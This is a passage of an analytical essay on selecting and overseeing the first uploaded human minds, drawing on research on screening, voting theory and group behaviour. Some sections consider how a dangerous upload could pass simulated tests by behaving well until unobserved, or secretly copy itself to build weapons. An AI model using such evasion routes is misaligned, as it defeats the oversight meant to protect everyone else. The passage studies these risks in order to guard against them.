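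Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) studied attitudes to uploading itself in *The dark path to eternal life*, asking 1,007 adults to judge a fictional scientist who uploads his own mind. More Machiavellian people tended to approve more, with a correlation of 0.18. The researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt), but that link was weak, and they tested Machiavellianism only afterwards. People who approve of someone else's upload also may not volunteer themselves.

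The correlation of 0.18 between Machiavellianism and approval of uploading matters more if only the keenest people apply. If both traits follow bell curves and the volunteers are the 1% of people who approve most, the most Machiavellian 2% of the population would make up about 5.5% of the volunteers. The tedious tests could make this worse, because the people who finish them will tend to be those who most want to be uploaded.

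Somebody also has to choose among the volunteers. In *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, McFarland and Carnahan (2009) pointed out that people's personalities affect both what they volunteer for and whether others select them. A funder who had spent billions of dollars on uploading might want to choose someone loyal, or might want to be uploaded first. Banning staff and their relatives wouldn't stop a funder from picking an old friend.

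One suggested way around the problem is to scan people who have died and had their brains preserved, since they would have no life left to risk. But people who pay to preserve their brains are unusual too, and nobody could interview them.

A lottery is more promising than advertising for volunteers. Althaus and Baumann mention in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that randomly chosen leaders are exactly as likely to be malevolent as the population at large. Winners could still refuse, so the person who accepted would be partly self-selected, but probably more ordinary than someone who answered an advertisement.

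### How common dangerous people are

Althaus and Baumann thought it would be crucial to screen the first uploads for malevolence. They focused on four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argued that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had shown such traits and that people who have them often gain power. Everyone has these traits to some degree, so any estimate of how many people are dangerous depends on the cutoff.

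*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. The figure was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R (the standard checklist) or one of its versions. Prevalence was 1.9% in samples from the general community, 8.1% among university students and 12.9% among people recruited through companies and professional organisations. The last figure comes from just 668 people, but it suggests that a project recruiting successful professionals could start with a higher share of psychopaths in its pool than one recruiting at random.

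The share of people who report malevolent attitudes varies widely with the survey question. According to *What is malevolence?*, nearly 17% of more than 37,000 people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 3% of people who took a related online survey had overall scores that would be worrying in someone with influence over very powerful AI. In a 2021 German survey, about 12% said they take revenge after a serious wrong. Hanna would probably answer no to all of these questions, since she does no more than withhold help from people who break promises.

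### Why they are hard to detect

Psychologists developed the PCL-R in prisons. It includes items on juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so someone who has never been caught will tend to score lower. Althaus and Baumann argued that the most dangerous people have enough charm and self-control to stay out of trouble, and know how important it is to seem kind. Such people can lie in questionnaires and interviews. They can also fool those who know them (Churchill and Truman both said that they trusted Stalin), which limits the value of asking old friends and colleagues.

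*What is malevolence?* reports that an intelligent person can manipulate every existing test. Brain scans might be harder to manipulate, but researchers would need examples of dangerous brains to develop the test, and the known examples are mostly people who got caught. Looking only for extreme scores could also be a mistake. *Reimagining malevolence* favours grouping people by their whole pattern of traits, because moderate levels of a trait may matter too.

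Devotion to a good cause doesn't prove much about a candidate either. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism. Some narcissists sincerely believe that only they can save the world, and this belief would probably make them more persuasive applicants.

### What screening can achieve

Suppose 2% of candidates are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly rejects 10% of the rest (all invented figures). Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 are dangerous and 4 of those pass, along with 882 of the other 980. So 4 of the 886 people who pass are dangerous, or about 0.5%. If self-selection raises the starting rate to 10%, 20 dangerous people and 810 others pass, so about 2.4% of those who pass are dangerous.

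In general, if a share d of candidates is dangerous, and the test catches a share s of them and wrongly rejects a share f of the rest, the dangerous share of those who pass is d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]. If some of the dangerous candidates can fake the test, s falls:

| Dangerous candidates the test catches | Dangerous share of those who pass, starting from 2% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
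| 80% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| None | 2.2% | 11.0% |

A test that rejects 10% of dangerous people and also 10% of everyone else is no better than choosing at random. If dangerous people can always fake their way past the test, it does slight harm, because it rejects only safe people.

A second test would help a lot if it were independent of the first. If 10% of candidates were dangerous to begin with, two independent tests, each as accurate as the original, would reduce the dangerous share to about 0.5%. But someone who can fool a questionnaire can probably fool an interviewer too. If the second test caught none of the dangerous people who had fooled the first, the share would be about 2.7%, slightly worse than after one test.

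The project also has to pick one person from those who pass, probably not at random. Suppose dangerous candidates are more charming, so that each is three times as likely to win the final round as each safe candidate. With 20 dangerous candidates and 810 safe ones, the chance of a dangerous winner is 60/870, or about 7%. This is a good reason for the long final stage that Feygin and colleagues proposed. Narcissists often make an excellent first impression, but other people can recognize the narcissism later. Months of living together might even reveal Hanna's attitude to promises, for example if another candidate kept promising to cook and never did.

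All these calculations assume that anyone who would be dangerous after uploading is already dangerous when tested. Suppose 30% (another invented figure) of the people who are safe today would become dangerous if they had vast power. No test of their present character could identify them. If 10% of candidates are already dangerous, the chance of choosing someone who is or would become dangerous would be 37% without screening and about 32% with the original test.

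### Testing the upload

Once Hanna was uploaded, engineers could also run a copy of her in a simulated world, let her believe she had gained control of it, and see what she did. They could then start other copies from the same saved state and give each a different situation, such as a rebellion or a town that had broken an agreement. If this worked, it could identify people who become dangerous only once they have power, which no questionnaire can do.

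If 1,000 copies each faced a different situation and all behaved well, the chance of serious misconduct in similar situations would probably be below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 1,000 behaved well (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). This estimate would hold only if the copies believed the situations were real.

The tests might well fail to expose a dangerous person. If the project had asked for Hanna's informed consent, it would have told her about the tests, and every copy would wake up remembering the conversation. A dangerous person's copies could then behave perfectly until they were sure that nobody was testing them. Engineers could keep the tests secret, but then she wouldn't have consented to them. The simulated world would also need convincing people in it, because Hanna would notice crude imitations, but if they were realistic enough to have minds of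 their own, a cruel copy would have real victims. An enhanced Hanna might also see through a simulation that had fooled her at ordinary intelligence, so passing the tests before enhancement might be weak evidence of how she would behave afterward.

The moral objection is that each copy may be a person, whom the project would deceive, perhaps frighten, and then possibly delete when it had its answer. Feygin and colleagues wrote that research on an upload would arguably fall under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for research on human subjects. They also asked whether an upload would be bound by a contract that only the original person had signed. The same doubt applies to consent, because Hanna can agree to the tests before the scan, but her copies would go through them.

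Engineers could reduce the harm by keeping the tests short and storing the copies instead of deleting them. Some people would think a few unpleasant hours were justified to avoid a tyrant who might rule forever. But the tests could skew the choice of candidate. Someone who readily agrees to have a thousand copies of themselves deceived may be brave, or may not care much what happens to the copies.

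### Philosophical skill and representation

A kind person can still have mistaken ideas about what is good, and as a superintelligence could impose them on everyone for a very long time. One advocate of uploading therefore suggested choosing the first few groups of uploads for their philosophical ability, to make them less likely to make a misconception permanent. A critic agreed that this would relieve the worry but expected many people to oppose it, because the candidates' views wouldn't represent humanity's. For example, the critic thought that philosophical ability either causes atheism or is correlated with it, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented among the candidates.

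How serious this is depends partly on whether moral questions have correct answers. If they do, and skilled philosophers are better at finding them, it matters less that their views are unusual. If there are no correct answers, as the advocate believed, philosophers can still spot contradictions in their own views, but it is much harder to explain why their values should count for more than anyone else's.

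Even a project that follows Feygin and colleagues' advice and recruits on every continent could end up with candidates who mostly agree about religion. Feygin and colleagues wanted candidates from many cultures, but they also wanted people who care relatively little about tradition, which they define to include religious customs. Willingness to be uploaded may also vary with religion. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, by Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, describes earlier research in which people who feared death more were more likely to approve of uploading, while religious people may have been less likely to.

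Religious people could object that an atheist upload doesn't share their beliefs, but atheists would have the same complaint about a devout one. If only one person is uploaded, one side of most human disagreements will have no representative.

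## When several minds are safer than one

Uploading several people would represent more sides of human disagreements, but it would also create more minds that could go wrong. Whether a community would be safer than Hanna alone depends mostly on how many members must agree before it acts and how independent they are, meaning how little we can infer about the others from one member's mistakes or bad character.

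### What a majority vote adds

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

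Suppose five independent voters are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or about 84%. With eleven voters, it would be about 92%. The majority does better than any one voter because the voters tend to make mistakes at different times, so the others can usually outvote whoever is wrong.

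Five copies of Hanna who always agreed would gain nothing from voting. They would all be right or all be wrong, so the majority of five, or even of a million, would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single copy.

Voting makes mistakes more likely if each voter is usually wrong. If each of five independent voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, so picking one voter at random would be better. At the 2019 workshop on brain emulation, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether AI would be safer in the hands of a few wise people or of the masses, and he favoured the masses. Wiley doubted this, because crowds can easily turn into mobs and a dominant group could outvote minorities every time. The jury theorem accounts for mobs, whose members are usually wrong, but not for the treatment of minorities, because a majority could be right about what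 is good for the majority and still harm everyone else.

A group can also do worse than its best member. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. This favors letting the best person decide, if someone knows who that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people often don't know, and that any substitute measure of competence may mislead them.

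The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. The eleven members of Hanna's community would be answering such a question if they voted on whether a dam will hold, but they may not be if they voted on whether to help a town that has broken an agreement. If there is no correct answer, a vote can't bring them closer to the truth, though it could still stop one of them from doing something the others found monstrous.

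### One dangerous member

If each member of a group independently has a chance q of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of n members is dangerous is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 2%, the invented rate used earlier for candidates, that chance is 18% for ten people and 87% for a hundred. If a single dangerous member can cause a catastrophe by acting alone, ten people are about nine times as risky as one.

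Requiring a majority reverses this. For six or more of eleven members to be dangerous, several unlikely things have to happen together, and the chance of that is about one in 37 million:

| | Hanna alone | Copies of Hanna who always agree | Eleven independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member can act | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| A majority must agree | 2% | 2% | about 1 in 37 million |

So a community is riskier than one person if any member can act alone, and much safer if a majority must agree. The risk depends on what the members are able to do, whatever they have promised. If one of the eleven could secretly copy itself onto other computers and build weapons there, the community would belong in the first row even if its constitution required six votes.

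The copies do equally well under both rules because they are either all safe or all dangerous. This would give them an advantage over a group of different people if nobody could stop a member from acting alone, but only while the copies stayed alike. If each of a thousand copies had an independent chance of one in 1,000 of becoming dangerous after the copying (another invented figure), the chance that at least one did would be 63%.

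Majority rule also makes a group safer only if most people stay decent. If each member had a 32% chance of being or becoming dangerous, as in the earlier illustration of screening when power corrupts some people, a group of eleven would have about a 10% chance of a dangerous majority, compared with a 32% chance that a single upload would be dangerous. But if power made 60% of people dangerous, a group of eleven would have a dangerous majority about 75% of the time, and a single upload would be safer.

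Sharing power might make each member less likely to become corrupt. In the earlier formula for power that corrupts, absolute power added 5 to Hanna's inclination to abuse others, taking her from −2 to +3. An eleventh of that power would add less than 0.5 and leave her at about −1.5. This may be too hopeful, because one of eleven people who rule the world might feel far more than an eleventh as powerful as a sole ruler.

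### Good people who act too soon

A group whose members can act alone is risky even if they all mean well. In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but one person's misjudgment of the risk was enough to cause a plague of rabbits.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explained why groups tend to be more likely to carry out harmful plans when any member can act alone. In their model, several people independently estimate a plan's value, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Each person wants to go ahead only if the plan would do good. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the plan is harmful, with a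 true value of −1. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the plan is good. If any of them can carry it out alone, the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone, and the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 85% with eleven.

The same thing happens in reverse if everyone has to agree, because the most pessimistic member then decides. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he stayed in the underworld. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

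Applying the model to eleven uploads shows how the decision rule trades one kind of mistake for the other. The good plan in this table has a true value of +1, and each member has a 16% chance of mistakenly opposing it:

| Votes needed | Chance that a bad plan goes ahead | Chance that a good plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 11 | 85% | almost certain |
| 6 of 11 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 9 of 11 | almost none | 75% |
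| 11 of 11 | almost none | 15% |

Giving every member a veto would be very harmful in an emergency. If a rival were about to switch on a dangerous AI and the community had a good plan to prevent it, there would be an 85% chance that somebody blocked the plan. Uploads running at 1,000 times human speed could fit a month of debate into about 43 minutes. But people often still disagree after hearing all the evidence, and a member who would never change their mind would block the plan however long the debate lasted.

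Bostrom and colleagues thought a majority vote would usually work well, because the result depends on the middle estimate rather than the extremes. For people who can't hold a vote, they suggested that someone about to act alone could ask why nobody else has, and lower their estimate of the plan's value accordingly. In one version of the model, where a plan is as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should act only if they estimate its value at more than 1. They also suggested letting one person decide, such as the tallest. That prevents the most optimistic member from always getting their way, but the group loses everyone else's judgement, so a community of uploads that adopted this rule would make decisions much as a lone upload would.

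One objection is that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, defends this kind of independence more generally. Bostrom and colleagues answered that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the right electorate might include people outside the group. Ellsberg might have won a vote among the American public. Similarly, a community of uploads could agree on something that nearly everybody else opposed. But independence is less appealing in a superintelligence, because its mistakes could be much worse than a person's.

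Errors and bad character can also combine. Suppose two of the eleven are dangerous and always vote for the harmful plan. They then need only four of the other nine to misjudge it, which raises the chance that it goes ahead from 0.4% to about 4%. That is still much safer than letting either of the two act alone.

### Does diversity beat ability?

A community might also think of better options to vote on than a thousand copies of Hanna would. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that teams chosen at random from a varied population did better than teams of the best individual performers. They argued that the best performers tend to think alike, and that this hurts a team more than their ability helps it.

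Their evidence came partly from a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). In the simulation, teams of solvers search for a high point on a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random height. Each solver has three numbers, such as 12, 4 and 5. It looks that many steps ahead and moves whenever it finds a higher point, until none of its numbers leads to one. The next member of the team then continues from there. Teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82 out of 100, against 92.53 for teams of the nine best, and the random team won in 97.6% of runs. On one loop, all nine of the best solvers used both 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

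Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson called trivial in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that no solver working alone always finds the best answer, that all the different solvers together always do, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. These assumptions immediately imply that a group containing every kind of solver beats a group of copies of the best one. Thompson objected that this has nothing to do with hiring people, because an employer can't clone applicants.

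A project with uploads could make many copies of one person. Thompson's objection is therefore a good reason to ignore the theorem when choosing staff, but it makes the theorem more relevant to a choice between a thousand Hannas and eleven different people. The theorem still doesn't fit uploads perfectly. Thompson pointed out that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, while ten humans probably wouldn't. Ten Hannas would divide up the walls and get much more done than one Hanna, but if she had never thought to check for damp, none of them would check.

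The theorem's other assumptions are harder to accept. Romaniega (2023) lists them all in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. Every solver must agree about which outcomes are better, and no solver may ever make an answer worse. These assumptions exclude members who have different values or are dangerous. The theorem may help us predict how well a community would solve engineering problems, but we can't use it to determine whether the community would be safe.

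The simulation has limits too. Thompson found that teams chosen to be as different as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than typical random teams, and concluded that randomness produced the result. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, calls most of the criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but describes the point about randomness as valuable. Grim and colleagues rejected that point as well. They found that teams whose numbers were chosen to cover as many different steps as possible beat the random ones.

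But they also found that the best performers on one random loop were no better than anyone else on the next, so their success was luck. When Grim and colleagues made the loops smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights, some solvers did well on loop after loop. Teams of the best then usually won by a small margin, unless there was a much wider range of methods to choose from. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that tests on people have also had mixed results, and mentions one that supported the claim and one that didn't.

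The case for diversity in a first superintelligence is strongest on questions where one person's habits of thought could lead to disaster. If Hanna never questioned an assumption behind a dangerous experiment, a thousand copies of her probably wouldn't either, but someone with different training might.

### How independent would the members be?

If the errors of any two members of a group have an average correlation of φ, then k members provide about as much independent information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent members. Eleven members count as eleven if φ is 0, 5.5 if φ is 0.1, and one if φ is 1. Adding members can never raise this number above 1/φ.

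The closest evidence about copies comes from people who guess the same thing more than once. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) studied 1.2 million guesses at the number of objects in a container at Dutch casinos. The average of many guesses from one person was barely better than the average of two guesses from different people. Two guesses from the same person had a correlation above 0.8 when made at the same time and about 0.5 when made several weeks apart. By the formula, any number of such guesses would be worth at most about 1.25 independent ones if made together, and about 2 if made weeks apart. A thousand copies of Hanna might do better if they led different lives for years.

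Enhancement could make the copies more alike. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. Averaging several of a person's estimates helped, but not after the person had practised with feedback, because their answers then hardly varied.

Different people also share errors. In the casinos' 2015 competition, more than 160,000 people made about 400,000 guesses, and their average (the geometric mean) was still 86% too high. They were all looking at the same container, and most apparently misjudged it in the same way.

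The best measurements of φ come from AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main test, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time, and the panel did no better than its best member. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the test, so people seem to be more independent than AI models.

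Uploads would be people, but they could make the same mistakes because they would share at least a culture, a scanning process and a selection committee.

Culture works like the casinos' container. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but they may all have read the same books. In a more realistic version of the jury theorem that allows for this, a very large group is right only as often as its members' shared evidence points the right way. If that evidence misleads people on 10% of questions (an invented figure), even an infinite group gets those 10% wrong. Choosing people from different countries and religions would help, but they would all have grown up in the same century. In many past societies nearly everyone accepted slavery, and eleven people from different trades would probably have voted to keep it.

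A selection committee might look for the same strengths in every candidate. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that people who are best at a task often approach it in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate AI models also make more similar mistakes, as do models from the same developer. Using models from several developers might not prevent this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors in rough numerical estimates, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. The committee could also misjudge every candidate's character in the same way. If a certain kind of charming liar can fool its interviewers, such people could fill several of the eleven places.

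Scanning could be the most dangerous shared cause because it could affect every member's conscience at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the emulation software leaves all the uploads without compassion. If there is no such flaw, each upload has an independent 2% chance of being dangerous. Hanna alone would be dangerous about 3% of the time. A majority of the eleven would be dangerous about 1% of the time, almost always because of the flaw. The community would still be about three times as safe as Hanna, but without the shared flaw it would be hundreds of thousands of times as safe. Adding members wouldn't help, since a hundred uploads made with the same software would have the same 1% risk.

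Separate teams with different software would help more, but there would need to be at least three. With two, one team would make at least six of the eleven uploads, and a flaw in its software could produce a dangerous majority. Three teams could make four, four and three uploads, so no single flaw would affect a majority, although four dangerous members would need to win over only two of the others.

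## How groups of people behave compared with individuals

Whether four dangerous uploads could win over two of their colleagues depends on how members of a group influence one another. The jury theorem leaves this out because it assumes that voters decide independently. Real groups talk before they vote, and their members may become loyal to each other and hostile to outsiders.

Psychologists and economists have often compared groups with individuals, and the results depend on what they measure. A group may reason better than one person but treat outsiders worse. It may also reason well and treat outsiders well, yet be unable to stop its worst member.

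### Solving problems together

Charness and Sutter reviewed experiments in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012) and concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. One of their examples, described in Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?* (2012), is a question about Linda, who is 31, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of people in early research chose it. Groups of two or three make this mistake less often.

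One likely reason is that a member who sees the answer can explain it to the rest. If that always worked, and each person independently had an 85% chance of missing the answer, a group of three would get it wrong 61% of the time (0.85³) and a group of eleven only 17% (0.85¹¹). Eleven fresh copies of Hanna would gain much less, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

*Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviewed 25 years of research and found that groups do especially well on problems where people recognise the right answer once they hear it. In one experiment, discussion reduced overconfidence by 24%. Groups also learn to predict other people's choices faster than individuals do. In the beauty-contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the average. If the others choose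 at random, the best choice is about 33. If they have all worked that out, it is about 22, and so on down to zero. Groups and individuals start with similar numbers, but groups choose lower ones from the second round on.

Group discussion doesn't have to be slow either, which matters if a community of uploads has to act in an emergency. Charness and Sutter (in *Suggested further reading*) describe two experiments, one on steering a simulated economy, in which groups needed no more information than individuals before deciding.

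But groups do worse on some problems. Kugler and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups were more likely than individuals to keep spending on failing projects that had already cost a lot of money, even though spending more would probably make things worse. A community of uploads might find it very hard to abandon a plan it had worked on for a hundred subjective years.

Discussion can also push people towards extremes. In an early experiment, Stoner asked people to advise someone who could work either on one hard problem with a large reward or on several easy ones with small rewards. They gave advice individually and then discussed the choice in small groups, which recommended the risky option more often. Later researchers found that some groups became more cautious instead. Discussion generally pushes members further in the direction they already lean. This is called group polarisation,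 and Kugler and colleagues found substantial evidence for it. Members want to look like good members of the group, and they tend to repeat what everyone already knows, so a fact that only one of them knows may never come up.

Polarisation would probably be worst in a copy group. If a thousand Hannas discussed people who break promises, they would all lean the same way at the start and might end up harsher than any of them had been alone. Eleven different people would disagree about promises, so they would have no shared leaning to strengthen. But they might well share a leaning on other subjects. As uploads, for example, all eleven might begin with a slight preference for giving uploads more of the world's electricity.

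Baumeister, Ainsworth and Vohs (2016) argued in *Differentiating selves facilitates group outcomes* that groups get some of their best results, and avoid some of their worst, when members form a shared identity and then take on distinct roles. Copies of a single upload could take on such roles within a morning, but it would take them much longer to develop into different people.

### How groups treat outsiders

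Much of the evidence on how groups treat outsiders comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game of cooperation and betrayal that researchers have also tried on language models. In *Are Japanese Groups More Competitive than Japanese Individuals?*, Takemura and Yuki had 160 students play it, some alone against another individual and the rest in groups of three against another group. If both sides cooperated, each earned three units. If both betrayed, each earned two. If only one betrayed, it earned four and the other earned one. Groups played for three times as much money, so that each person had the same amount at stake. Before each of the ten decisions, the two individuals, or one representative from each group, had 15 seconds to talk. Individuals betrayed 26% of the time and groups 50%.

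Psychologists call this difference the discontinuity effect. It was larger in most of the American experiments that Takemura and Yuki used for comparison. On average, individuals in those experiments betrayed the other side 15% of the time and groups 51%, and the gap ranged from 19 to 47 percentage points.

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons and confirmed that groups generally compete more than individuals. The gap was larger when members made a joint decision, when people could talk freely, and when the two sides' interests conflicted severely. It was also larger against an opponent whom the experimenters had told to cooperate than against one who responded to each move in kind. This is a bad sign for people outside a ruling community of uploads, who might be unable to respond in kind.

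Researchers usually explain the effect by fear and greed. Members of a group may expect another group to cheat and decide to cheat first. They may also be greedier than they would be alone, for several reasons:

- Other members encourage them.
- Nobody can tell who was responsible for the decision.
- They feel that they ought to put their own group first.
- They can tell themselves that they are being selfish for their friends' sake.

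Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, tested the pressure to put one's own group first. They told some of their 236 participants that they would have to discuss their choices afterwards with the two people on their side of the laboratory. Expecting this discussion raised the rate of betrayal from 26% to 50% when those two people belonged to the participant's own group, but made no clear difference when they were merely other participants (17% without it and 14% with it).

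Scrutiny from the other group seems to have the opposite effect. In *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (1995), group members cooperated more when they expected the other group to see their votes. So uploads who had to explain themselves only to each other might treat humanity worse than uploads who voted in secret.

Uploads might also feel like a group more strongly than most colleagues do. *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports that sets of three people competed more with other sets when the members of each set shared a common fate. Eleven uploads on the same computers would share a common fate, since one power cut could stop them all.

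The people outside might not act as a group, which could help them a little. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group*, two individuals competed least, two groups competed most, and a group facing an individual fell in between. However, Kugler and colleagues mention two other studies that didn't find this pattern.

Uncertainty might do more to make groups cooperate. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther found that groups cooperated less than individuals when the payoffs were certain, but more when chance affected the payoffs. One explanation they proposed is that people in groups want to avoid guilt and blame. This is encouraging because most important decisions are uncertain, but a community that nobody could hold accountable would have less reason to worry about blame.

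### Groups that have more power than their opponents

In most of these experiments, the two sides had equal power, but a community of uploads that ruled the world would have far more power than anyone else. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) describes an older experiment in which three groups of four people folded origami for money. One group could confiscate what the others had made. That group earned the most, and the experimenters wrote of its "remarkable callousness".

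Wildschut and Insko's own experiment compared powerful groups with powerful individuals. They had 398 British students play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma or an unequal version of it. Some believed that they were playing for themselves, and others that they belonged to a group of about ten that would decide by majority vote. Overall, 74% of the group members chose to compete, compared with 63% of the individuals. The results varied with how much control each side had:

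| Position of the player or group | Individuals who competed | Group members who competed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 43% | 69% |
| More control over the other side's earnings | 84% | 87% |
| Less control over the other side's earnings | 65% | 68% |
| More control over its own earnings | 74% | 75% |
| Less control over its own earnings | 54% | 74% |

Individuals competed much less than groups when power was equal, but hardly less when they had more power than the other side. This change in the gap was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The effect of having more power was clearer, as 80% of powerful players competed, compared with 65% of weak ones.

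This weakens the discontinuity effect as an argument for a lone upload. Hanna might treat people better than a group would if she were their equal, but as the first superintelligence she wouldn't be. Still, these students chose only once, for credits they could exchange for a reward, and they might have behaved differently if they had been deciding how strangers would live.

### Whether groups restrain their worst members

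Discussion can undo the protection that a majority vote should give against one selfish member. Kugler and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Morgan and Tindale in which a single member who wanted to betray the other side persuaded the rest of the group to do so in more than half of the cases.

Suppose each person has an independent 10% chance (an invented figure) of wanting to betray outsiders. If three people vote without talking, a majority will want to betray them only 2.8% of the time. But exactly one of the three will want to 24.3% of the time, and if that person persuades the others in half of those cases, the group will betray outsiders about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for one person acting alone. The previous calculations about eleven uploads assumed that safe members would keep voting safely, so they could be far too optimistic if dangerous members are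 persuasive.

Other experiments also suggest that selfish members have a lot of influence. In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to divide some money, and if the other side refuses, neither gets anything. When groups made the proposals, the offers that their most competitive members had made individually best predicted the group's offer. But Charness and Sutter mention an experiment in which pairs decided how much money to give away, and the more generous partner had more influence. Kugler and colleagues point out that other participants could easily identify these pairs, which may have made them want to look generous. In a later experiment, groups of three who discussed their decision by computer gave away almost 40% less than individuals.

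National leaders have had far more power than anyone in a laboratory experiment, but it is hard to tell how much difference they make. An economy may improve because a country has a new leader, or the country may have changed leaders because its economy was bad. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, which may happen because a country is already in trouble. They compared average economic growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, and checked whether growth changed more than it usually did in that country.

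Their main statistic, J, would be about 1 if leaders made no difference. It was 1.31, so the variance of these changes was 31% higher than normal. If each new leader's ability is unrelated to the last one's, the size of the effect is roughly θ = σ√((J − 1)/T), where σ is the normal variation in annual growth (about 6 percentage points) and T is five years. This gives a θ of about 1.5, so a leader who was one standard deviation better than average would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

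Nearly all of this came from autocracies, where the figure was 2.1 points. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. Institutions seemed to matter among autocracies too. Autocrats had strong effects in countries without political parties but no detectable effect in countries with them. Their effects were also much stronger where there was no legislature. In China, the best-known case, the economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao, in the years the data cover, and by 5.9% a year after he died.

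The result is less certain for democracies than for autocracies. Only 22 of the leaders ran democracies, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and one of the two statistical tests found some effect when Jones and Olken classified democracies differently. Democracies may also choose similar leaders one after another, in which case replacing one would change little even if nobody restrained them. That would be as much an argument for choosing the members of a community of uploads carefully as for sharing power among them.

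Jones and Olken also found that growth was as likely to fall as to rise after a leader's death. Restraint therefore seems to prevent unusually good government as well as unusually bad government. If Hanna would be a wonderful ruler, ten colleagues with votes would probably make her rule less good. Accepting that loss is worthwhile if a terrible ruler would do more harm than a wonderful one would do good, especially if nobody could undo the harm.

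These results give little support to Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt. Neither a leader's age nor the length of their rule predicted whether economic growth would improve once they were gone. But these leaders ruled for decades at most, and growth is a poor measure of corruption.

### Mass killing

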